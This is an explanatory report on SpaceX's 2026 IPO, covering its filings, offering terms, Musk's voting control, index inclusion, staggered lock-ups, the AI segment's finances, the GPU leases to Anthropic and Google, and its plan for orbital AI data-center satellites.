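# SpaceX's 2026 IPO and its plan for up to one million AI data-center satellites

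## What did SpaceX file in spring 2026, and what is an IPO filing?

On April 1, 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that SpaceX had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. SpaceX is the American rocket, satellite and artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2002 and still runs. Its IPO took place in June and was the largest in history. SpaceX wanted the money partly for a constellation of up to one million satellites carrying AI computers that run on sunlight. The company now calls the constellation Starmind, and the US communications regulator licensed it on November 25, 2026.

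The April reports relied on anonymous sources. Lipschultz and Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals*, reported for Bloomberg that SpaceX had sent a draft IPO filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, and was on track to list in June. They reported that SpaceX could seek a valuation of more than $1.75 trillion and raise as much as $75 billion. The largest IPO at the time was that of the oil company Saudi Aramco, which raised $29 billion in 2019.

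The draft is now public. The cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reads "As confidentially submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission on March 30, 2026," so SpaceX filed it two days before the news came out on April 1. Some later accounts give April 1 as the filing date, including Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

In the March draft, SpaceX had not yet filled in the number of shares, the price range, the stock exchange, the trading symbol or the names of the banks. The $1.75 trillion and $75 billion figures were therefore targets that people described to reporters, not terms in the filing. Lipschultz and Ludlow wrote that SpaceX was considering two classes of shares, which would give insiders extra votes, but the draft already included them. Each Class A share, the kind on sale to the public, would carry one vote, and each Class B share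 would carry ten. Class B holders would also elect a majority of the board. SpaceX stated in the draft that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes.

SpaceX submitted a second confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 7. The draft listed Nasdaq as the exchange, SPCX as the symbol, and five lead banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan. Bloomberg's sources had named the same five banks on April 1, which suggests they knew the deal well.

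### How a company goes public

A company that sells shares in the United States must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. For an IPO, it normally registers on Form S-1. Most of that form is the prospectus, in which the company describes its business, its finances, the terms of the sale and its plans for the money. Private companies publish little, so most buyers first see full accounts in the prospectus. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a staff guide for small investors, the prospectus is often the only place investors can find the information they need to decide whether to buy.

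SEC staff check the document for gaps, unclear passages and breaches of the accounting rules, then send comments, and the company revises it. Once the comments are settled, the staff declare the registration "effective" and the sale can proceed. The company and the others who prepared the filing remain responsible for its accuracy. The staff do not judge whether the shares are worth buying, so the SEC's clearance of SpaceX's prospectus does not mean it judged whether computers in orbit will work or make money.

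In the "Risk Factors" section of a prospectus, management must set out what could seriously harm the business or the value of its shares. Lawyers tend to draft this section broadly, because a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue if it occurs. A warning there is not a forecast, but it does show what the company's managers and lawyers thought they could not leave out. SpaceX's warnings cover the orbital data centers.

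Filing confidentially lets a company send its draft to the SEC, receive comments and make corrections before competitors, customers or the press can read it. If market conditions worsen, the company can drop the plan without having published its accounts. It can also gauge investors' interest in the meantime, and Lipschultz and Ludlow reported that SpaceX was planning investor briefings for April.

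Congress created the option in 2012 for "emerging growth companies", a category that now covers firms with less than $1.235 billion in yearly revenue. SpaceX, with $18.7 billion in 2025, is too big to qualify, but SEC staff opened the procedure to every company in July 2017 through the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). The March draft also leaves out the names of SpaceX's banks. A 2025 change allows companies to do this in a first draft, as the law firm Fried Frank explained in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025).

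A company can keep its registration statement confidential only until 15 days before its road show, the round of presentations at which executives and banks pitch the shares to investors. By then, it must publish the statement and all earlier drafts. SpaceX filed publicly on May 20. According to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a notice to investors, it opened a website with its road show on June 4, exactly 15 days later. The March 30 document is public only because the rule also covers drafts.

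### What SpaceX was by then

SpaceX began as a rocket company. The first stage of its main rocket, Falcon 9, lands after launch and flies again. SpaceX reported in the March draft that it had launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year since 2023. The satellite plan depends on its larger rocket, Starship, which had made 11 test flights by the end of 2025 and had yet to enter service.

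Most of the revenue came from Starlink, which sells satellite internet access. At the end of 2025, Starlink had more than 8,900 satellites and about 8.9 million subscribers. By SpaceX's count, those satellites made up about three-quarters of all active maneuverable satellites.

SpaceX had owned its third business, xAI, for only weeks. It acquired the company, which Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the Grok family of AI models, on February 2, 2026. The acquisition included X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which xAI had bought in March 2025.

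Reports of the merger usually value SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, or $1.25 trillion together. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes these figures to people familiar with the deal, and a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima (2026) attributes them to documents for investors. Some accounts value xAI at $125 billion instead, which is almost certainly a slip because $1 trillion and $125 billion do not add up to $1.25 trillion. The Journal also reported that xAI's investors received roughly 20% of the combined company, which is consistent with the $250 billion figure, a fifth of the total.

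Steve Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, told the Journal that outsiders could not know how accurate the values were. Neither company traded on an exchange, and Musk controlled both. The two boards settled on round numbers after Morgan Stanley, which worked for both sides, estimated that SpaceX could be worth up to $1.26 trillion and xAI up to $294 billion. The bank gave no fairness opinion, a formal statement that the price of a deal is reasonable. SpaceX's $1 trillion valuation was a quarter higher than the $800 billion implied by a sale of existing shares seven weeks earlier.

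The merger affected SpaceX's reported profit more than its revenue. Because Musk controlled all the companies involved, SpaceX restated its past results as if xAI and X had already belonged to it. When the prospectus came out, Fortune (2026) reported that revenue on that basis rose by about a third, from $14.1 billion in 2024 to $18.7 billion in 2025. Axios put the 2025 net loss at $4.9 billion. In the March draft, the rocket and Starlink businesses together had adjusted earnings (profit before interest, tax and some other costs) of $7.8 billion on $15.5 billion of revenue, close to the figures SpaceX had given investors before the merger, about $8 billion on $16 billion. The loss came with the AI business, including X, which added $3.2 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

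### Where the million satellites came from

In April nobody outside SpaceX, its advisers and the SEC could read the draft, so articles about the offering combined the leaks with what Musk and the company had said elsewhere. The most striking number, one million satellites, came from an application to a different regulator. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they use radio frequencies, for permission to launch a new system. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a February 4 notice inviting public comment, gives the system's size as "up to one million satellites". That figure is an upper limit and does not commit SpaceX to launching any satellites.

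The two boards fixed their merger values on the same Friday, and SpaceX announced the merger the following Monday. Via Satellite (2026) covered the two steps as one story. In his memo on the merger, which Telecompetitor quoted at length, Musk repeated the figure of a million satellites and went further, predicting launches every hour and millions of tons of satellites a year. He had also told the World Economic Forum in January that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". He made these predictions outside the registration process.

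In the draft itself, SpaceX gave a vaguer and larger figure, "potentially millions of satellites", and said it believed its rockets and factories could make that possible.

SpaceX was considering an IPO to pay for computing in orbit before the merger. On December 12, 2025, its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, wrote to shareholders that the company was preparing for a possible offering in 2026, though whether and when it would happen was "still highly uncertain". The Jakarta Post (2025), carrying a Reuters report on the letter, listed Johnsen's proposed uses for the money: more frequent Starship flights, AI data centers in space, a Moon base and missions to Mars. The letter also set a price of $421 per share for the sale of existing shares. According to Fortune (2025), that was nearly double the July price of $212. SpaceX has since split each share into five, so the $421 price is equivalent to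 $84.20 today.

### Watts and orbits

Companies usually describe plans for AI computing in watts, a unit of power, rather than in numbers of chips or calculations. Chips differ widely in speed and improve every year, so a chip count soon means little. Power is easier to compare, and it often limits a project because a data center can run only as many chips as its power supply and cooling allow. A gigawatt of compute means enough machines to draw one billion watts. The amount of calculation those machines can do depends on their chips and rises with each generation.

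In his memo, Musk assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellites, so every million tons would add 100 gigawatts. SpaceX describes its group of data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, among the largest anywhere, as "gigawatt-scale", so Musk was proposing to launch the equivalent of roughly a hundred of them a year.

The satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground where Starlink already operates. The short distance keeps signal delays low, and a rocket can carry more there than to higher orbits. A satellite at these heights circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours, and on most paths it passes through the Earth's shadow on each orbit, which cuts off its solar power. SpaceX intends to use sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near the poles and keep a fixed angle to the Sun. Some of these orbits stay in daylight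 almost all the time.

### Timeline, December 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | SpaceX tells shareholders that it is preparing for a possible IPO in 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | SpaceX applies to the FCC to launch up to one million data-center satellites |
| February 2 | SpaceX completes its acquisition of xAI |
| March 30 | SpaceX submits its first confidential draft to the SEC |
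| April 1 | The press reports the confidential filing |
| May 7 | SpaceX submits a second draft, now naming Nasdaq and the lead banks |
| May 20 | SpaceX files its prospectus publicly |
| June 4 | SpaceX opens its road show website |
| June 12 | The shares begin trading, after a sale at $135 each |
| November 25 | The FCC licenses the constellation, now called Starmind |
| Early December | A 180-day lock-up, the period in which many earlier investors agreed to limit their selling, nears its end |

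## How large was the offering, and how have the shares done since?

SpaceX sold its shares in June, on terms very close to the $1.75 trillion valuation and $75 billion sale in the April 1 reports. Later reports had raised the valuation to more than $2 trillion. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3, the company planned to sell 555,555,555 new Class A shares at $135 each, for a total of about $75 billion. The sale would leave about 13.08 billion shares across both classes, worth $1.77 trillion at that price.

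The banks also had a standard option to buy 83,333,333 more shares at $135. In such deals, the banks sell more shares than the company has offered, then cover the extra shares by using the option if the price rises or buying in the market if it falls. SpaceX's price rose, and the extra $11.25 billion brought the total to about $86 billion, almost three times Saudi Aramco's record of $29 billion. SpaceX expected to keep $85.7 billion after costs.

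The banks earned about $500 million, or 0.66% of the original $75 billion offering, compared with a more usual 4% to 7%. They took no commission on the extra shares. The New York Times reported in April that Musk had required the banks to subscribe to Grok, and that some had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on it.

Buyers in the IPO paid far more per share than Musk and the other existing investors, who had paid an average of $6.48 by SpaceX's calculation. Before counting the extra shares, the new buyers supplied 48% of all the money that shareholders had put into the company and received 4.2% of the company.

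### One price, set in advance

SpaceX announced a price of $135 a share on June 3, the day before it opened its road show website. In most IPOs, the company first publishes a price range, its banks collect orders during the road show, and the company and banks then set the price based on demand. Reuters called SpaceX's approach "take-it-or-leave-it" pricing.

SpaceX did not formally set the price until June 11, when it confirmed $135 for all buyers. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, dated June 5 and written for buyers in seven European countries, set a ceiling of $162, 20% above the expected $135. Investors who bid less than $135 could not expect any shares. The banks were not obliged to buy the shares until they signed an agreement at the end of the offer period.

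Strong demand had not raised the offering price, so it pushed the shares up on the first day of trading instead. They closed at $161 on June 12, up $26, or 19%, from the offering price. On 639 million shares, that gain was worth $16.6 billion, which went to the people who had received shares and not to SpaceX.

Many of those investors were individuals, for whom SpaceX planned to set aside about 30% of the offering, an unusually large portion. Up to 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the original total, were for individuals in Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and three Nordic countries, and SpaceX ran further public offerings in Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. It also reserved up to 5% for employees and people its executives picked, who could include friends and family. These buyers could sell their shares immediately.

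Robin Wigglesworth, an editor at the Financial Times, thought the large allocation to ordinary investors was a bad sign, because companies usually make such allocations when professionals will not pay the price. The first-day rise in the shares is evidence against his view, but not decisive evidence. When few shares are on the market, a modest number of eager buyers can push the price up even if most professionals stay away.

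### Musk's votes

Musk held about 82% of the votes after the offering. He owns nearly all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and convert to one-vote Class A shares if he sells them to outsiders. All the Class A shares together, including Musk's own, carry about 11.5% of the votes.

Musk can already vote 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned. He will earn most of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least one million people on Mars. Without these shares, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

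The same filing shows that other shareholders can do little about it. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he holds more than 90% of that class. Shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf must together own at least 3% of the shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price. SpaceX's bylaws also rule out class actions unless the company agrees to one. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, law professors who study companies with controlling shareholders, argued that the structure gives Musk substantial value at public investors' expense and distorts his incentives.

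### A small float and new index rules

Even with the extra shares, the public could trade only about 5% of SpaceX at first, compared with above 90% of Apple and Nvidia. A small supply of tradable shares matters more when some investors have to buy, as index funds do. An index fund copies a published list of stocks and holds each in proportion to its weight in the index. When the index's provider adds a company, every fund that tracks the index has to buy the shares at that day's price.

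Nasdaq used to make a newly listed company wait at least three months, and as long as a year, to enter the Nasdaq-100, its index of large companies. SpaceX made early entry a condition of listing on Nasdaq. On March 30, the day SpaceX sent its first draft filing to the SEC, Nasdaq cut the wait to 15 trading days. For companies with a very small float (the shares available for public trading), Nasdaq also triples the float when it calculates their weight in the index. Even so, SpaceX started at about 1% of the index. It would have started at roughly 5% if Nasdaq had counted all its shares.

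Other index providers added SpaceX sooner. After five trading days, the Center for Research in Security Prices added it to the index that Vanguard uses for its broad US stock funds. The Russell 1000 added it about a week later.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, consulted investors in the spring and kept its rules for joining the index. A company must have traded for 12 months and made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. The 12-month rule alone keeps SpaceX out until June 2027. S&P planned to admit the company sooner to its total-market indexes, which are broader but less widely followed.

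Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, accused SpaceX of "manufactured scarcity". He expected index funds to need $30 billion to $50 billion of the shares. At the offer price, that is between a third and well over half of what SpaceX sold. George Pearkes, an investment strategist, predicted that the price would rise very fast and then fall hard, leaving small investors with large losses. Eric Gardner of the newsroom More Perfect Union called the deal a transfer of wealth from everyday investors to insiders.

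The shares were scarce partly because of the valuation. At $1.77 trillion, SpaceX needed to sell only about 4% of itself to raise $75 billion, and selling 10% would have raised $177 billion. Existing holders could have increased the float by selling some of their own shares in the IPO, as they do in many others, but none did, and lock-ups then kept their shares off the market. SpaceX also chose to ask for early index entry.

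A typical retirement saver had little money in SpaceX at first. The New York Times calculated that someone with $50,000 in a fund covering the whole US market would own about $57 of SpaceX, or roughly 0.1%. If the shares had lost half their value, that saver would have lost less than $30. Rodney Comegys, an investment chief at Vanguard, made the same point about very large IPOs in general. Savers in funds that track the Nasdaq-100 had more at stake, because SpaceX made up about ten times as large a share of those funds.

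### Up to $211, then below the offer price

SpaceX was worth about $2.1 trillion at the close on June 12, which made it the sixth most valuable company listed in the United States and Musk the first trillionaire. Within about a week the shares peaked at $211, valuing the company at nearly $2.8 trillion.

Ten days after the listing, SpaceX began selling bonds to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term debt, which was due in September 2027. SpaceX had said in its European prospectus that it might repay some of the loan with money from the IPO if it could not refinance it. Investors ordered more than three times the $20 billion of bonds on offer, so SpaceX raised the sale to $25 billion. The bonds mature between 2031 and 2056 and pay 5.35% to 6.65%, which implies $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of interest a year. Shareholders disliked the sale,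 and the share price dropped, although only about $5 billion of the debt was new.

About a month after the IPO the shares fell below $135, days after most of the underwriting banks published much higher price targets. By late July they had lost about half their peak value, and Musk was no longer a trillionaire. The rise and fall match what Pearkes predicted, but this does not show that anyone planned it, since the bond sale and doubts about the valuation also pushed the price down.

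The shares later partly recovered, then fell again, from $145.23 in late October to $127.44 on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). At the November price, investors who bought in the IPO had lost about 6%, and those who bought at the peak had lost 40%. Investors who bought in the private sale of December 2025, at the equivalent of $84.20 a share, were still up about 50%.

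### Better results, heavier spending

The autumn decline followed a strong quarter. SpaceX published its second set of results as a public company on October 20. Revenue rose 161% from a year earlier, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) put revenue for July to September at $14.6 billion, up from $5.6 billion, and net income at $4.4 billion, compared with a $1.1 billion loss in the same months of 2025.

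Most of the growth came from AI. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) reported AI revenue of $7.6 billion, more than Starlink's and just over half of the total. The AI business had brought in $818 million in the first quarter. Gerut attributed the increase to leases of computing capacity, including reported deals with Anthropic and Google, and to Grok and the acquisition of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The leased computers are in data centers on the ground.

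Capital spending, which goes into long-lived assets such as data centers and rockets, exceeded revenue by $5 billion in the same quarter. That puts capital spending at about $19.6 billion, close to the $20.7 billion SpaceX spent in all of 2025.

### The staggered lock-ups

Many IPOs have a single lock-up of about 180 days, after which all existing holders can sell. SpaceX divided its holders into groups and released their shares in steps. The schedule below comes from the June 3 filing, with calendar dates worked out from the June 11 pricing.

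| Date | Shares released, at most |
|---|---|
| Second trading day after the first quarterly results | 912 million, plus 456 million if the price had held at least 30% above $135 |
| Five dates from August 20 to October 24 | 319 million to 328 million each time |
| October 22, after the third-quarter results | 1.3 billion |
| December 8, day 180 | 798 million, or 328 million if the 456 million had already been released |
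| Six dates in 2027, ending after the second-quarter results | 1.76 billion in total, from large holders who accepted a longer lock-up |
| June 12, 2027, day 366 | 6.4 billion, all of them Musk's |

The additional 456 million shares would be released early only if SpaceX's stock closed at $175.50 or higher on five of the ten trading days up to its first results. The stock had fallen below $135 by mid-July, so it almost certainly missed that condition and the larger figure applies on December 8. Holders may be free that day to sell shares worth about $100 billion at the late-November price, which is more shares than SpaceX sold in the IPO.

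The December 8 shares are the last to be released from the 180-day group. *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) described them as the last shares held back, but about 60% of the company, including all of Musk's shares, stays locked until 2027. Goldman Sachs can waive the restrictions early, although the agreement provides no automatic early release for Musk's shares.

As many as 3.9 billion shares had come out of lock-up by early December. Together with the shares sold in the IPO, that is about a third of the company, compared with the 5% that the public could trade in June. Holders who are free to sell may choose not to, but many have large gains to protect or cash in. Robert Greifeld, a former head of Nasdaq, said in an interview that investors with twentyfold returns might not care much about the exact price they sold at.

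The releases also make index funds' small initial holdings of SpaceX less reassuring, because a company's index weight rises as more of its shares can be traded. Once index providers count a third of the company, the saver with $50,000 would hold about $400 of SpaceX at the June price, seven times as much as at the start. Funds have to buy these shares as early investors become free to sell them, which gives those investors a steady set of buyers.

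### What the money is for

SpaceX said in one sentence of the prospectus that it intended to use the proceeds to expand its AI computing infrastructure, improve its rockets and launch sites, and enlarge its satellite constellations, with the remainder going to general corporate purposes. It gave no dollar amount for any of these uses and did not mention orbital computing among them, although the data-center satellites could fall under any of the first three. SpaceX added that management would have "significant flexibility" in spending the money.

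SpaceX has therefore not committed any stated part of the $86 billion to computing in orbit, although Johnsen's December 2025 letter to shareholders named AI data centers in space among the uses of the money.

SpaceX's recent spending gives some idea of where the IPO money is likely to go. The AI business received $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion in capital spending in 2025, and $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. All of SpaceX's working AI data centers were on the ground. The company also spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025. At the third-quarter rate of capital spending, the net proceeds of the IPO would last just over a year, not counting cash from the business.

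The prospectus ties part of Musk's pay to data centers beyond Earth. About 302 million of his unearned shares, worth $41 billion at the IPO price, become his only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and completes off-Earth data centers that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. SpaceX's data centers on the ground had about one gigawatt in March 2026, a hundred-thousandth of that.

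## How did the prospectus present SpaceX as an AI business?

In 2025, the last full year before SpaceX went public, AI was its smallest business by revenue and its largest by capital spending. SpaceX reports results in three segments: Space, which includes the development of Starship; Connectivity, which is mostly Starlink; and AI. The AI segment includes the social network X, so X's advertising revenue counts as AI revenue. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from SpaceX's *Prospectus Summary*, part of the June 3 filing.

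| | Space | Connectivity | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 3.2 | 18.7 |
| Operating profit or loss, 2025 | −0.7 | 4.4 | −6.4 | −2.6 |
| Capital spending, 2025 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 20.7 |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Operating profit or loss, first quarter of 2026 | −0.7 | 1.2 | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| Capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 10.1 |

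Connectivity's operating profit more than doubled in 2025, but the AI segment's loss exceeded that profit by $2 billion. AI accounted for 17% of SpaceX's revenue that year and 61% of its capital spending. In the first quarter of 2026, AI's share of capital spending rose to 76%, and SpaceX spent more than nine times as much on AI facilities and equipment as the segment earned in revenue.

Some accounts of the IPO put SpaceX's 2025 AI loss at about $1.2 billion, much less than the operating loss of $6.4 billion. The smaller figure appears in SpaceX's IPO factsheet and measures adjusted earnings, which exclude depreciation and some other costs. Depreciation spreads the price of a chip or a building over the years the company expects to use it. It is one of the main costs for a business that buys chips by the hundred thousand, so the operating loss is the better guide.

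### A $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX justified this spending with the size of the market it hoped to win. It estimated its total addressable market, the yearly revenue available in all the markets it wants to enter, at $28.5 trillion, and called it the largest "in human history". The estimate excludes China and Russia, and is close to the yearly output of the US economy.

| Market | SpaceX's estimate | Share of total |
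|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |
| Starlink broadband and mobile | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| Space | $370 billion | 1% |

The four AI lines add up to $26.5 trillion, or 93% of the total, and one of them accounts for $22.7 trillion. Businesses spend far less than that on software each year, so the figure makes sense only if AI takes over a large part of the work that employers now pay people to do. SpaceX and Tesla are working toward that with Macrohard, a planned system of AI agents that would carry out whole office workflows on a computer.

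Investors can learn from the estimate which markets SpaceX's managers are aiming for and how large they think those markets could become, but not how much of them SpaceX will win, when, against which competitors or at what profit. In 2025 the AI segment's revenue was about 0.01% of the AI market that SpaceX described. Winning 1% of the business applications market would bring in $227 billion a year, 12 times the whole company's 2025 revenue, so a small change in the market share an investor assumes greatly changes the company's estimated value.

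Revenue from renting out computers in orbit would fall mainly under AI infrastructure, a much smaller category that makes up 8% of the total and also includes every data center on the ground. To reach the larger sum, SpaceX would have to get businesses to choose its AI products over those of its rivals.

SpaceX cautioned that its market figures were partly management's estimates and asked investors not to give them "undue weight". In the March draft, it named only the publishers of its industry data, including the World Economic Forum. In the May draft, it gave titles and authors, and the World Economic Forum source was an article by Philip Johnston, chief executive of Starcloud, a startup that wants to build data centers in orbit. SpaceX did not say in the list which figures came from which source, so the article may not have contributed to the market estimate.

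The prospectus emphasized AI throughout. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* found that AI terms made up 47% of the words associated with SpaceX's business segments across nearly 300 pages. Seven of SpaceX's 12 growth strategies were about AI, including one to earn more from X.

### Renting computers to rivals

By June, much of the AI revenue SpaceX could point to came from renting out computers, a business not mentioned in the summary of its March draft. In May it agreed to rent computers to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. Anthropic would get the use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that run most AI, at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centers around Memphis. It would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's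 2025 revenue.

SpaceX announced a similar contract with Google on June 5, a week before its shares began trading. Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30 billion in all, for roughly 110,000 GPUs. That is about $8,400 a month per chip, more than twice Anthropic's price of about $3,800. Newer chips or tighter supply could explain the gap.

Either side could end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and the Google contract on the same notice after December 31, 2026. According to Virginia Business, which quoted the filing, SpaceX had to provide Google with the GPUs by September 30. If it was still short after a further month, Google could cancel the contract or keep the GPUs it had and pay proportionately less.

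The two contracts together were worth roughly $75 billion if they ran to the end. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis, that the customers were bound to pay at most about $9 billion of that. This figure is somewhat too low because, for Anthropic, it includes only the notice period and omits the three months before notice could be given. Including those months raises the maximum to about $13 billion, with $7.5 billion from Anthropic and $5.5 billion from Google. SpaceX later reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed that quarter, which suggests that it too counted little beyond what customers could not cancel.

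On May 28 Musk wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's" and that SpaceX might need the computers back if capacity became very tight. The next day SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements with its prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) that SpaceX cited the 90-day exit to argue that it did not have to. Investors in the IPO therefore had SpaceX's summary of the terms but not the contracts.

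SpaceX collects rent on its chips however well Grok sells. But its customers keep all rights to the models they run on them and can move to another supplier when a lease ends. The chips also lose value as faster ones come out. A company that sells its own AI can charge for the quality of the model, and customers who have built their work around it are slower to leave. However, the company has to keep the model competitive.

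Morningstar argued that if Grok were SpaceX's main advantage, Anthropic would be the least likely company to rent the servers that train it. This overstates the case, because Google sells its own models while serving as one of Anthropic's long-term computing suppliers, and SpaceX said it had enough capacity left to train the next version of Grok. But SpaceX had been spending heavily on those data centers to build its own AI, and their best customer turned out to be a competitor. The leases support one assumption behind the orbital plan, that AI companies will pay SpaceX for very large amounts of computing.

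SpaceX also sought to sell more of its own AI. In April it obtained an option to buy the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor for $60 billion in shares. It would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had not gone ahead. SpaceX said Cursor's users produced valuable training data for Grok, such as their prompts and successive revisions of code. SpaceX (2026) announced in its second-quarter results that it had agreed to the purchase.

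### The contracts since June

With the new leases, the AI segment's revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter to $2.56 billion in the second. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the new cloud agreements supplied $1.6 billion of the second-quarter total. The rest of the segment, mainly Grok and X, brought in a little under $1 billion, up roughly 30% from a year earlier if leasing revenue was negligible then. The segment still lost $1.26 billion, about half its first-quarter loss.

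Nearly all the leasing revenue seems to have come from one customer. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026), SpaceX disclosed that a "Customer B" accounted for 19.5% of the company's revenue, about $1.5 billion. The Next Web took the customer to be Anthropic, which fits the size and timing of the contract.

In the third quarter, SpaceX renamed its AI segment Super Intelligence, and the segment's revenue nearly tripled again, to $7.56 billion. Gerut put the whole company's operating income at $2.79 billion and Connectivity's at $2.37 billion. That leaves about $0.4 billion for Space and AI, compared with a combined loss of $3.1 billion in the first quarter.

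SpaceX's spending on AI has grown even more in dollar terms. S&P Global (2026) put AI capital spending at $15.8 billion in the second quarter, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) put it at $16.44 billion in the third. In the first nine months of 2026, SpaceX spent about $40 billion on AI facilities and equipment, three times as much as in all of 2025, while the segment took in $10.9 billion of revenue. The analyst Craig Moffett argued that the buildout needs customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX did not disclose in its filing how much AI revenue came from such customers.

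Anthropic has since agreed to rent far more computing capacity from SpaceX. The prospectus for Anthropic's own IPO, filed in the autumn, contained newer terms than SpaceX's. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, put the maximum value of the SpaceX contracts at $84.5 billion. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month under two agreements, two and a half times the June figure. Either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, but cannot give that notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest they could end is April and May 2027.

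Google's contract was still in place in late November, after the deadline and the extra month had passed. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026) reported Musk's claim at the time that Google wanted more capacity. Musk is the seller, but Google could have left by then if it was unhappy about missing chips. Either side can give notice from January.

SpaceX has come to depend on Anthropic and Google. In August, it told investors that it still aimed to reach $100 billion of annualized revenue by the end of the year, and that leasing would contribute most to near-term growth. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $58 billion a year. After full delivery, the two customers would together pay about $48 billion a year, almost half the target.

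Anthropic has a reason to leave its SpaceX agreements eventually, because short-term computing costs it more than long-term capacity. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in one quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). It has also committed to longer contracts with suppliers including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but much of that capacity arrives after the SpaceX agreements could end, so leaving in the spring of 2027 would be hard if demand for Claude holds up. Anthropic should have more choice by 2028, the year SpaceX hopes to launch its first orbital data centers.

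### From the March draft to the June filing

Between the confidential draft of March 30 and the filing of June 3, SpaceX narrowed several claims about what it had achieved, or would achieve, in AI and orbital computing. It left the market estimate unchanged.

| Subject | March 30 | June 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of orbital deployment | No date in the summary | "as early as 2028" |
| Engineering already accomplished | "all the key technical challenges" | "the key technical challenges" |
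| Future cost of running AI | "the lowest cost per token" | "meaningfully lower" cost per token |
| Data center construction cost | $2.7 million per megawatt | "considerably lower than industry benchmarks" |
| Evidence that Grok is a leading model | "a broad range of challenging benchmarks" | One named test of scientific reasoning |
| Computing capacity on the ground | 0.7 gigawatts | About 1.0 gigawatt |
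| Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla | No caveat about the agreement | Specific projects "not yet been determined" |

A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model processes, and AI companies measure their costs per token much as power companies measure theirs per kilowatt-hour. In March SpaceX expected to have the lowest cost per token of anyone. By June it expected only to lower its cost, partly through its own future chips and partly through solar power in orbit, where it thought each additional unit of energy would cost very little.

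The deleted construction cost drew the most attention. In March SpaceX said it had spent $2.7 million per megawatt to build the site now called Colossus II, compared with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. Morningstar calculated that even at double SpaceX's figure, Anthropic's rent would repay the construction cost in 2.2 months. That is far too optimistic for the whole investment, because construction costs of this kind normally exclude the chips. SpaceX's AI segment spent about $20 billion between January 2025 and March 2026 to reach roughly a gigawatt, or about $20 million per megawatt. At that cost, the roughly half a gigawatt that Anthropic first rented would take about eight months of rent to pay back, not counting electricity, staff and other running costs.

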